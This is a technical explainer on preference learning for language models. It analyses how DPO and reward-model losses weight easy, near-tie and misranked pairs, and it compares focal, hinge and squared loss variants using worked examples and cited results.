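# Weighting Training Examples in Preference Learning for Language Models: Hard Pairs, Loss Shapes and Teacher Targets

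## Preference pairs and the standard losses

Preference learning is a late stage in training a language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, in most cases, to answer instructions by imitating good answers. Developers now train it on comparisons, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Comparisons are attractive partly because they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

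Developers use such comparisons in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model, a network that gives each response a numerical score, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, they train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods are based on the same loss function (the quantity that training reduces), which applies one rule to every comparison. But some comparisons are obvious, some are nearly even, and some are mislabeled, so researchers have asked whether all of them should count equally and have tried many ways of weighting them differently.

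### Where the pairs come from

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Human labellers usually see a prompt and two responses, then pick a winner, declare a tie or mark the strength of their preference on a scale (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *RewardBench*). Some projects have labellers rank more responses at once. OpenAI's InstructGPT project had them rank four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt are so similar that a reward model overfits if they enter the dataset as separate examples, so the InstructGPT researchers averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs, an early case of weighting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that most teams discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response won.

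Because human labelling is slow and expensive, most of the popular datasets for DPO and its relatives now use labels from a language model. Lambert names UltraFeedback as the first prominent one. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. For each instruction, they collected responses from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 received the instruction and all four responses together and scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written standard for each score. In a separate pass, it received each response alone, wrote a critique and gave one overall rating. The dataset yields about 340,000 pairs, while Anthropic's Helpful set, the largest human-labelled dataset compared with it, has 118,263.

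A "binarized" version of UltraFeedback reduces this to pairs of chosen and rejected responses. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), the response with the highest overall score becomes the chosen one, and the rejected one is picked at random from the other three. The rejected response may be the runner-up, almost as good as the winner, or it may be the worst of the four, and without the scores there is no way to tell which.

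More recent recipes label responses by which model wrote them. According to Lambert, the chosen responses for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 come from a 32-billion-parameter model, and the rejected ones come from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward-model loss

To turn pairs into a training signal, developers nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of response A beating response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

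P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. Here z is one response's reward minus the other's, so equal rewards give the first response a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives it 73% and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The model allows for disagreement among annotators by giving the lower-reward response some chance of being preferred. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, which depends only on the difference between them.

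A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that puts out one number. During training it scores both responses of a pair. The reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one is the model margin, m. Training searches for the parameters under which the recorded labels are most probable, and this comes to the same thing as minimizing the average over all pairs of

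loss = −log sigmoid(m)

The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2, and 2.13 at a margin of −2. A pair is easy for the model if its margin is wide and positive, and hard if its margin is small or negative. A hard pair with a negative margin is also misranked, since the model scores the rejected response higher. A pair's gradient weight, which is how strongly it affects the parameter update, also depends on m.

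### The DPO loss

In RLHF, the reward model next supplies the target for reinforcement learning. The language model in training, which the literature calls the policy, produces responses, and the algorithm adjusts it to maximize

average reward − beta × KL(policy, reference)

The reference is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and beta controls how strongly that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing responses that the reward model no longer scores accurately, or produce only a few high-scoring responses.

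Rafailov and colleagues started from the known exact solution to this problem. For a response y,

best policy(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z

Here Z is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is too expensive to compute in practice, and for that reason the formula had been of little direct use. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward:

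r(y) = beta × log(best policy(y) / reference(y)) + beta × log Z

Z depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses of a pair. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference the Z terms cancel. What is left is the implicit reward, beta times the log-ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. Putting it into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

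loss = −log sigmoid(beta × log[policy(chosen) / reference(chosen)] − beta × log[policy(rejected) / reference(rejected)])

The expression inside the sigmoid is again a model margin, m, so DPO minimizes the same −log sigmoid(m) as reward model training. DPO computes m from the probabilities of whole responses.

An invented pair shows the arithmetic. The log-probabilities are negative because a long response has a tiny probability under any model.

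| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference | −45 | −38 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −42 | −40 |
| Log-ratio | +3 | −2 |
| Implicit reward at beta = 0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

The margin is 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. Before the first DPO update, the policy and the reference were the same model, so both log-ratios and the margin were 0 for every pair in the dataset, and no pair was easier than another.

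A positive margin in DPO means that the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is higher under the policy than under the reference. The policy may still be more likely to write the rejected response, as in the table, where the rejected response is about seven times as probable as the chosen one (the log-probabilities differ by 2, and exp(2) is 7.4). Both probabilities can also fall while the margin grows, and Lambert reports that this often happens in DPO.

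If beta were 0.5 and the probabilities stayed the same, the margin would be 2.5 and the loss 0.08, so a pair that looked fairly hard would now look easy. A larger beta lets the policy reach a given margin while staying closer to the reference, so beta limits how far the policy moves in DPO, as the KL penalty does in RLHF. Margins from two DPO runs with different betas are not directly comparable.

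Rafailov and colleagues use the model that generated the responses as the reference model when it is available. Otherwise, they fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use that, which reduces the mismatch between the reference and the source of the data.

### Three measures of difficulty

The word "margin" has two meanings here. In DPO training, it is the difference between the two implicit rewards, written as m in the formulas above. In Meta's training of the Llama 2 reward model, it was a number derived from the annotators' ratings. Lambert gives the example of a chosen response rated 5 and a rejected one rated 2, which gives a margin of 3. "Difficulty" has an even looser meaning. Researchers may call a pair difficult because the model gets it wrong, because the ratings are close or because people disagree about it.

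The model margin is specific to one model and changes with every update. The rated gap is the difference in quality between the two responses according to annotators, a judge model or a separate reward model. It is fixed in a finished dataset, but it depends on who did the rating and how. UltraFeedback contains two versions, one from the average of the four aspect scores and one from the overall rating. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on each version, mixed with the same human-labelled data. The model trained with aspect scores picked the human-preferred response in 65.2% of pairs from OpenAI's WebGPT dataset, compared with 62.0% for the model trained with overall ratings. The rated gap is also not on the Bradley-Terry scale, so a gap of 3 points on a five-point form does not necessarily correspond to a 95% chance of winning.

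The true share is the proportion of annotators who would prefer the chosen response if a great many of them saw the pair. The Bradley-Terry model is meant to estimate this share, but a dataset with a single label per pair does not contain it. Lambert and colleagues note that on older human-labelled test sets, disagreement between annotators limits the accuracy of any reward model to between 60 and 70%. If 65% of people would pick a response, a perfect predictor still matches only 65% of their individual votes. When the share is near one half, the pair is a near-tie, and the label carries little information. Labels from judge models have the same problem. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare pairs of very similar answers from the same model, then swapped the order. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases, and in 30%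 it favoured whichever answer came first.

If the Bradley-Terry model holds and training has fitted it perfectly, the sigmoid of the model margin equals the true share, so a near-tie should have a margin near 0. A small margin can therefore mean either that the model has not yet learned the preference or that there is none to learn, and the margin alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

In another invented pair, the prompt is a question about getting red wine out of a carpet. The chosen response has eight numbered steps and some chemistry, and the rejected one has three sentences of instructions that would also work.

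| Measure | Value | How the pair looks |
|---|---|---|
| Model margin | −1.2 | Misranked: the model gives the chosen response a 23% chance of winning |
| Rated gap | 5 − 3 = 2 points | A clear win, according to a judge model that favours detail |
| True share | 52 of 100 annotators | A near-tie |

A method that concentrates on misranked pairs would train heavily on this pair, and so would a method that relies on the judge's ratings. But the correct margin, given the true share, is log(0.52 / 0.48), or 0.08. Training that pushes the margin up to 2 would teach the model a strong preference for length that the annotators do not have.

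### How researchers measure the results

Most experiments in this field report one or more of four benchmarks. Three of them test the finished language model, using a judge model to score its answers. MT-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, each with a follow-up question. A judge such as GPT-4 compares two models' answers or grades a single answer. GPT-4's verdicts matched people's over 80% of the time, about as often as people's matched one another's.

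AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the opponent. The score is a win rate, the average probability the judge assigns to the tested model's response being better. Because judges favour long answers, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a logistic regression that predicts the verdict from the model, the difference in length and the instruction, then sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate. Prompting GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or verbose moved its raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) still found a swing from 23% to 29% for a smaller model under length control.

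Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) filtered them from about 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models. A judge model such as GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with a fixed baseline model's response on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the two responses in the opposite order.

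RewardBench tests reward models without using a judge. It measures accuracy, which is how often a model gives the higher reward to the better of two responses, on chat, safety and reasoning pairs whose labels people have verified. It can also test DPO models through their implicit rewards. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), sets one correct response against three wrong ones for most prompts, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it on average. It also includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To score well on these, a reward model must give every correct answer a higher reward than every wrong one and keep the differences among the correct answers small.

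## Which pairs supply the training gradient

Reward-model training and DPO both minimize −log sigmoid(m), so the same derivation shows how strongly a pair affects training in both. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which changing the parameters slightly would raise the loss fastest. At each training step, the optimizer computes this gradient and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. The gradient for a batch is the average of its pairs' gradients, so a pair whose gradient is close to zero has almost no effect on that step, however often pairs like it occur in the data.

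### The two factors

The parameters affect a pair's loss only through its model margin. By the chain rule, the gradient is therefore the slope of the loss at that margin times the gradient of the margin itself. The slope of −log sigmoid(m) is −sigmoid(−m), and the margin is one score minus another, which gives

gradient of the loss = −sigmoid(−m) × [gradient of r(chosen) − gradient of r(rejected)]

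The gradient weight, sigmoid(−m), is the probability that the model gives to the opposite of the recorded label, so it measures how wrong the model is about the pair.

| Model margin | Model's probability for the recorded label | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.119 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 0.881 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.982 |

The weight cannot exceed 1, so a pair that the model gets badly wrong counts at most twice as much as a pair with a margin of 0. The weight can get arbitrarily close to 0, and a pair with a margin of 4 counts 1/28 as much as one with a margin of 0.

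The bracket is a vector with one entry per parameter, describing the change that would raise the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. In DPO it equals beta × (gradient of log policy(chosen) − gradient of log policy(rejected)). The reference model is fixed, so it does not appear in the bracket, but it still affects the weight through m.

### Two claims about dominance

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) claim in *DA-DPO* that easy pairs dominate the training of multimodal models, which take images as well as text. When they used DPO to stop such models from describing things that are not in the picture, the models' general abilities got worse, which they attributed to an imbalance between easy and hard pairs in the data. To check, they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open multimodal model, on 90% of a preference dataset and tracked the implicit rewards on the remaining 10%. They sorted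 these held-out pairs into four equal groups by how far apart existing vision-language models scored the two responses. The rewards in the easy groups stayed above those in the hard groups throughout training, across three random seeds.

This shows that the model learned easy pairs better, not that easy pairs supplied most of the gradient. The loss would produce the same curves if easy pairs had contributed heavily for a short while and almost nothing afterwards. The experiment also used other models' scores to sort the pairs, so "easy" is closer to a wide gap in ratings than to a wide margin under the model being trained.

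The opposing claim is that near-ties dominate the gradient, because the model cannot tell which response is better and their weight stays at one half. No work cited here argues exactly this for language models, but several come close. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) warns that pairs with small reward differences and large probability errors "can dominate the gradient". In its example, the model gives the better solution a 50% chance in a pair with a large difference in quality and an 8% chance in a pair with a negligible difference. The weights are 0.5 and 0.92, so the second pair gets the larger update. That pair is a near-tie by its rated gap, but it gets the higher weight because the model misranks it.

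*Rewarding DINO* (2026), a paper on learning robot task rewards from images, observes that the pairwise logistic loss concentrates on "ambiguous or misordered pairs". In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) makes the stronger claim that gradients are largest where the model gives the two responses similar scores. This is inconsistent with the table above, where the weight is 0.5 at equal scores and rises toward 1 as the model becomes confidently wrong.

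### One batch at different stages

A hypothetical batch of 1,000 pairs shows when each claim would be right. Suppose for now that the bracket has the same size for every pair, so each group's summed weights measure its contribution.

| Group | Pairs | Weight per pair | Summed weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (m = 4) | 700 | 0.018 | 12.6 | 6% |
| Near-ties (m = 0) | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 50% |
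| Misranked (m = −2) | 100 | 0.881 | 88.1 | 44% |

Easy pairs make up 70% of the batch but supply 6% of the weight. At these margins, they would have to outnumber near-ties by 28 to 1 to match their total weight. Some datasets may come close to that ratio, such as those that pair a strong model's responses with a very weak model's, but a mixed dataset is unlikely to.

Before the first DPO update, however, every margin is 0 and every weight is 0.5, so each group contributes to the gradient in proportion to its size: 70% from the pairs that will turn out to be easy, 20% from the near-ties and 10% from the pairs that will end up misranked. A reward model begins in nearly the same position if its new output layer starts with small random values. Somewhat later, the easy pairs might have reached a margin of 2 and the misranked ones −1. The easy pairs then contribute 33% of the gradient, the near-ties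 39% and the misranked pairs 28%.

So the easy-pair claim fits the first part of training, and the near-tie claim fits a later part, at least in a batch like this one. The early part could matter more than its length suggests, since its updates shape the margins of the other pairs. DPO has no misranked pairs at the first step. A pair becomes misranked when updates from other pairs push its margin below zero. For example, if most chosen responses in the data are long, the policy learns to favour length, and the margin of a pair with a short chosen response becomes negative, which increases that pair's weight.

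### Noise from near-ties

Gradient weights measure the size of each pair's push and ignore its direction. Take two responses, A and B, and let p be the model's probability that A wins and q the true share of annotators who prefer A. If the label names A, the update raises A's score relative to B's in proportion to 1 − p. If it names B, the update lowers it in proportion to p. With labels drawn at random from annotators, the average push is

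q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

A calibrated model's probabilities match the true shares (p = q), so the average push is zero. Individual labels still move the model, and the variance of the push is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an exact tie, 0.09 when 90% of annotators agree and 0.02 when 98% do. A calibrated model therefore has nothing more to learn from near-ties on average, but they add more noise to its updates than any other pairs.

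How much this matters depends on whether the pushes cancel. Suppose the 200 near-ties in the batch differ mainly in length and annotators are indifferent to length. Annotators will prefer the longer response in about half of these pairs and the shorter one in the rest, so most of the pushes cancel, typically leaving a net push of around 0.5 × √200, or 7. If the 700 easy pairs all push in one direction, they add up to 12.6. They could then move the model further in that direction than the near-ties do, even though they carry only 6% of the summed weight and the near-ties carry 50%.

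Gradients cancel in this way only along features that many pairs share. Each pair also has features of its own, such as an unusual name or turn of phrase, and no other pair offsets the gradient along those. Relabeling the same pairs would help, because a second annotator might disagree with the first. But most preference datasets rely on a single rater or publish only the majority's choice, as Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Each further pass over such a dataset therefore pushes the model in the same direction again.

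With one fixed label, the loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. With the true share as a soft label, the minimum would be at the correct margin, which is 0.08 for the red-wine pair in the previous section. To lower the loss on a fixed label, a large model can memorize some peculiarity of the pair and raise the margin well above what the annotators' views would justify. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, reports that the standard Bradley-Terry loss often produces sizeable margins on tied pairs. Training for a single pass limits the problem because it uses each label only once.

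A near-tie keeps its weight of one half only until the model memorizes its label. Suppose that training on the invented batch continues until the near-ties reach a margin of 2, the misranked pairs climb back to 0 and the easy pairs reach 6. Near-ties then supply 32% of the total weight, misranked pairs 66% and easy pairs 2%. Because a near-tie's weight falls as soon as the model overfits, a falling weight is poor evidence that the model has learned something true about the pair.

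### When the two responses are alike

The size of the bracket varies between pairs, although the calculations so far treated it as equal for all of them. In DPO, when two responses open with the same words, the gradients for those words are identical and cancel in the subtraction, so only the part from the first difference onward contributes.

For reward models, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out the size of the bracket. A typical reward model turns the prompt and response into a long vector h, its internal representation of the text, and a final layer computes the reward as w·h + b, where w is a vector of learned weights and b a constant. For that final layer, the size of a pair's gradient is exactly

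sigmoid(−m) × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖

The second term is the distance between the two representations. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues assume that texts with nearby representations also have similar gradients. The size of the whole gradient is then at most the same product times a constant. Under this assumption, close representations guarantee a small update. The limit does not guarantee that distant representations produce a large one, but in the measurements, gradients grew steadily with distance among pairs with nearly the same margin.

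The effect of distance can outweigh that of the gradient weight. Suppose a reward model misranks two nearly identical pieces of code, with a margin of −2 and a distance of 0.1, and correctly ranks two very different chat responses, with a margin of 2 and a distance of 1. Multiplying each pair's gradient weight by its distance gives 0.088 for the code and 0.119 for the chat responses, so the correctly ranked pair changes the final layer more.

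On RewardBench, the reasoning category had the smallest average gradient and the smallest distances between paired responses, while safety and chat pairs were much further apart. Safety pairs can be far apart because a refusal and a compliant answer have little text in common, whereas the two responses in a reasoning pair can be nearly identical. In one coding pair, both responses are Go functions that look for the largest prime factor of n, and they differ by a single letter. The correct function checks whether the candidate factor j is prime, and the incorrect one checks n instead.

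The proposed remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

average distance / distance between this pair's representations

The average is updated over recent batches, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Training treats the multiplier as a constant, so the model cannot lower its loss by pulling representations apart. Pairs closer than average get more weight and pairs further apart get less, while the overall scale of the loss stays about the same. Without the running average, one model's average RewardBench accuracy fell to 67.8%, below the 72.3% of the standard loss.

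Xie and colleagues trained two small base models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

| Base model and dataset | Average, standard loss | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.3 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.2 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
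| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

NormBT's gain is mostly in reasoning, as the analysis predicts. On pairs where the two losses led to different verdicts, its advantage was also greatest at small distances. Outside reasoning the results were mixed, and the Llama model trained on Skywork data lost about two points in chat and one in safety. A repeat with five random seeds and 40,000 pairs gave an average gain of 1.5 points and a reasoning gain of 5.2 points, with an uncertainty of about 2. On RewardBench 2, one model's score rose from 30.1% to 34.2%.

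Part of NormBT's improvement may come simply from limiting large gradients. Gradient clipping, a routine safeguard that shrinks any batch's gradient above a set size, does not change the relative weight of pairs within a batch. It still raised reasoning accuracy from 75.4% to 78.0% in the Gemma and Unified-Feedback setting, about half of NormBT's gain.

The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 402 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a larger reward model gave higher scores to NormBT's picks. The larger model was trained on the same collection of feedback, so its scores were not a fully independent check. The researchers did not use the new reward models to train a language model with reinforcement learning.

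The distance term also complicates the case against near-ties. If the near-ties in the invented batch are near-duplicates, with one fifth of the distance of the other pairs, their share of the gradient drops from 50% to 17%. The standard loss then already suppresses much of their noise, and NormBT would undo this. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that small distances come both from near-duplicates, which carry little information, and from decisive differences that the model has trouble detecting. They filtered out pairs with identical ratings and warn that their method could amplify noise on noisier data. Some near-ties, however, differ greatly in wording. Two poems on the same subject can be equally good and share hardly a line, and such a pair has a high weight, a large bracket and an arbitrary label.

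### Why DPO rarely reverses a ranking

In 2024 Chen and colleagues reported that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs, even though training should correct them if they carry the highest weights. Their test of correct ranking was whether the policy gave the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one, not whether the model margin was positive. As the previous section showed, a pair can fail their test and still have a positive margin.

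By this test, four widely used open models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, ranked only 40 to 42% of pairs correctly in a validation set from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and preferences. Chosen responses tend to be longer, and longer texts have lower probabilities. Adjusting for length raised accuracy to 53 to 54%, still close to guessing.

To find out what the models could have achieved, Chen and colleagues derived the policy that perfect training on the true shares would produce, assuming that the Bradley-Terry model holds:

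policy(chosen) / policy(rejected) = reference(chosen) / reference(rejected) × (share / (1 − share))^(1/beta)

With beta at 0.1, a true preference share of 65% multiplies the reference model's ratio by about 490, while a share of 52% multiplies it by only 2.2. Ideal training would therefore correct most of the reference model's errors on pairs with a clear preference but leave many near-ties in the wrong order. Across a range of beta values, the median ideal accuracy was between 73% and 99%, depending on the model and the adjustment for length. The actual models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of this ideal.

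The researchers then tracked the rankings while training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's human-labelled helpfulness and harmlessness data. In the Pythia run that they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily, mostly because margins widened on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. At the lowest validation loss, where training would normally stop, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had changed to the right one.

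The gradient weight explains much of this. At the first step, every pair gets a weight of 0.5, including pairs that the reference model ranks in the wrong order. For such a pair, let c be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the chosen one. The policy reverses the order only when the model margin reaches beta × c, and the weight shrinks as the margin grows toward that value.

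| c | Margin needed at beta = 0.1 | Loss at that margin | Gradient weight at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The first row is the invented pair from the previous section, where the chosen response had a log-probability of −45 and the rejected one −38. The second row is plausible for a long chosen response, because log-probabilities add up over all its words. By the time the policy is about to reverse its ranking of that pair, the pair has long been easy and contributes almost nothing to the gradient. This agrees with the finding that the hardest pairs to learn were much longer than the easy ones.

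Chen and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective is ill-suited to correcting even mild errors in the reference model. It is less clear whether a better policy would correct them. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in training, it rose together with the model's win rate under a GPT-4 judge. As the parameters moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though test loss was still falling. Forcing more pairs into the right order could therefore make the model's writing worse. The training experiments used only one dataset.

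Later work disagrees about how to treat pairs that are hard to learn. *FocalPO* (2025) reshapes the loss to lower the weight of misranked pairs and focus on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. It judges the ranking by the model margin, so at the first step it treats every pair alike, including those that the reference model misranks. Qiu and colleagues instead try to limit the influence of easy pairs.

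*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. It sorted preference pairs by the gap between their scores and ran ordinary DPO on subsets of 5,000 pairs each, so easy pairs had no advantage in number. The models trained on wide-gap pairs learned faster, reached larger model margins and had higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2, both with and without length control. Training on small-gap pairs was slow and the margins stayed narrow, so those pairs kept higher gradient weights, yet the model learned less from them. This is what the noise argument would predict, but the chosen responses in wide-gap pairs may also be better answers to learn from, which would confound the comparison.

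## Changing the shape of the loss

The simplest way to change how much a pair counts is to replace −log sigmoid(m) with another function of the same margin m. The pair's gradient weight is then the downward slope of the new function at m, and the rest of the training code stays the same. Pairs with the same margin always get the same weight. At the first DPO step every margin is 0, so changing the function can only make the whole update larger or smaller.

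### Focal loss

Most losses of this kind derive from focal loss, which *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced for finding objects in photographs. The paper's detector checks about 100,000 locations in each image, and only a few contain an object. The rest are background, and most are easy to recognise. Each easy location adds little to the loss, but when background outnumbers objects by 1,000 to 1, these small contributions together overwhelm the few that matter.

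Focal loss multiplies the standard loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes confident in the right answer:

loss = −(1 − p)^g × log p

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct label, and g sets the strength of the effect. At g = 0 this is the standard loss. At g = 2, the value that worked best for Lin and colleagues, the loss is 1/100 of the standard loss for an example with p = 0.9, but at least 1/4 of it for an example with p below 0.5.

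For a preference pair, p is sigmoid(m). Both (1 − p)^g and log p change with the margin, and p itself changes at the rate p(1 − p), so the product rule gives

gradient weight = (1 − p)^g × [(1 − p) − g p log p]

The first term in the bracket is the standard weight. The second comes from the fact that raising p also lowers the factor in front of the loss, and it is positive because log p is negative. At g = 2, a pair with a margin of −2 therefore has a weight of 1.08, above the standard 0.88, although the factor is below 1. If a programmer treats the factor as a constant when computing the gradient, the second term disappears, the weight becomes (1 − p)^(g + 1), and the same pair gets 0.68.

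Suppose an image has 1,000 background locations with p = 0.99 and one object with p = 0.01. Under the standard loss, the background has a combined weight of 10 and the object has a weight of 0.99. Focal loss with g = 2 changes these weights to 0.003 and 1.06. On the COCO object-detection benchmark, the best fixed weights for objects and background gave an average precision of 31.1, and focal loss raised it to 34.0.

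Preference data rarely has an imbalance like this. In the invented batch of 1,000 pairs from the previous section, easy pairs outnumber misranked ones by 7 to 1, and the standard loss already reduces the easy pairs' share of the gradient to 6%. Lin and colleagues also initialised their network to give every location a 1% chance of containing an object, which made the background easy from the first step, whereas DPO starts with p = 0.5 for every pair.

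Lin and colleagues also point out that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which lowers the weight of examples with large errors in case they are outliers. In preference data, a large error may well come from a wrong label. The red-wine pair from earlier, on which annotators split 52 to 48, has a margin of −1.2. The standard loss gives it 1.5 times the weight of a pair at margin 0, and focal loss with g = 2 gives it 2.9 times the weight.

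The exact formula matters little, at least for images. Lin and colleagues got 33.9 from a plain logistic loss made four times steeper, −log sigmoid(4m) / 4, where m is the network's score for the correct label. In DPO, multiplying m by 4 is the same as multiplying beta by 4, so a developer can get this effect without a new loss. But the larger beta also holds the policy closer to the reference.

### Focal losses for reward models

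Reward-model developers adopted the idea to stop easy pairs from taking over. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2 Technical Report*, describe a reward model trained on up to 2.4 million pairs for InternLM2, a family of open language models. To prevent overfitting on a large number of easy samples, they used the loss

−(1 − 2 × max(0, P − 1/2))^g × log P

where P is sigmoid(m) and g is 2 by default. When the model ranks a pair wrongly, P is below 1/2, the factor equals 1, and the loss is the standard one. When the model ranks the pair correctly, the factor becomes (2(1 − P))^g, which makes the loss 2^g times ordinary focal loss.

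The two pieces meet at a margin of 0, where the gradient weight jumps from 0.5 just below to 1.19 just above. A pair that the model has barely ranked correctly therefore receives a larger weight than any misranked pair, whose weight cannot exceed 1. For correctly ranked pairs, the weight stays above that of the standard loss up to a margin of about 0.8, then falls quickly. Cai and colleagues describe the factor as making the loss larger for difficult samples and smaller for easy ones, but the gradient weight increases most for pairs the model has only just ranked correctly.

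Cai and colleagues also added a penalty, −0.02(log(x + 5) + log(5 − x)), that keeps each score x between −5 and 5. On an easy pair where the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one −2, the penalty pulls each score back toward 0 dozens of times harder than the focal loss pushes it outward. The standard loss would push the scores outward several times harder than the penalty pulls them back. The margins of easy pairs should therefore stop growing much earlier with both the focal factor and the penalty than with either alone.

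*AdaJudge* (2026), by Miao, Liang and Du, uses a milder version to train reward models on about 40,500 human-labelled pairs. The loss for a pair is −w × (1 − p)^g × log p, where p = sigmoid(m / T). The temperature T flattens the sigmoid slightly, and w depends on how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response. The model built on Qwen3-4B uses g = 0.9 and T = 1.3, while the two other models use g = 0.5 or 0.7 and T = 1.2.

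Miao and colleagues report higher accuracy than baselines built on the same language model. With Qwen3-8B, for example, accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose from 67.3% to 71.1%. The baselines used the same focal objective, so the gains come from the network's new layers and its way of combining information across a response. None of the published comparisons removes the focal term.

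### Hinge and squared losses

Focal loss modifies the logistic loss, while other methods replace it. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that a loss for yes-or-no classification can be turned into a preference loss by applying it to the DPO margin, m. The logistic loss gives DPO, the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), gives SLiC, and the squared loss, (m − 1)², gives IPO.

The hinge loss gives every pair a weight of 1 until its margin reaches 1, and a weight of 0 after that, so it treats slightly and badly misranked pairs the same. The squared loss gives a pair with margin m a weight of 2(1 − m), which grows without limit as the pair gets worse and turns negative above a margin of 1. When the weight is negative, the update reduces the margin. IPO, which uses the squared loss, therefore pushes every pair toward a margin of exactly 1, whereas DPO keeps widening the margin.

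The table gives the gradient weights at five margins. The last column applies them to the invented batch (easy pairs at a margin of 4, near-ties at 0, misranked pairs at −2). Only the proportions within a row matter, since the learning rate can offset a difference in overall scale. The AdaJudge row uses the Qwen3-4B settings and leaves out w.

| Loss | m = −4 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 | Shares of easy / near-tie / misranked pairs |
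|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 6 / 50 / 44% |
| Focal, g = 2 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.00002 | 0 / 36 / 64% |
| InternLM2, g = 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 or 1.19 | 0.019 | 0.00007 | 0 / 53 / 47% or 0 / 73 / 27% |
| AdaJudge, g = 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 2 / 48 / 50% |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 67 / 33% |
| Squared | 10 | 6 | 2 | −2 | −6 | 81 / 8 / 12% |

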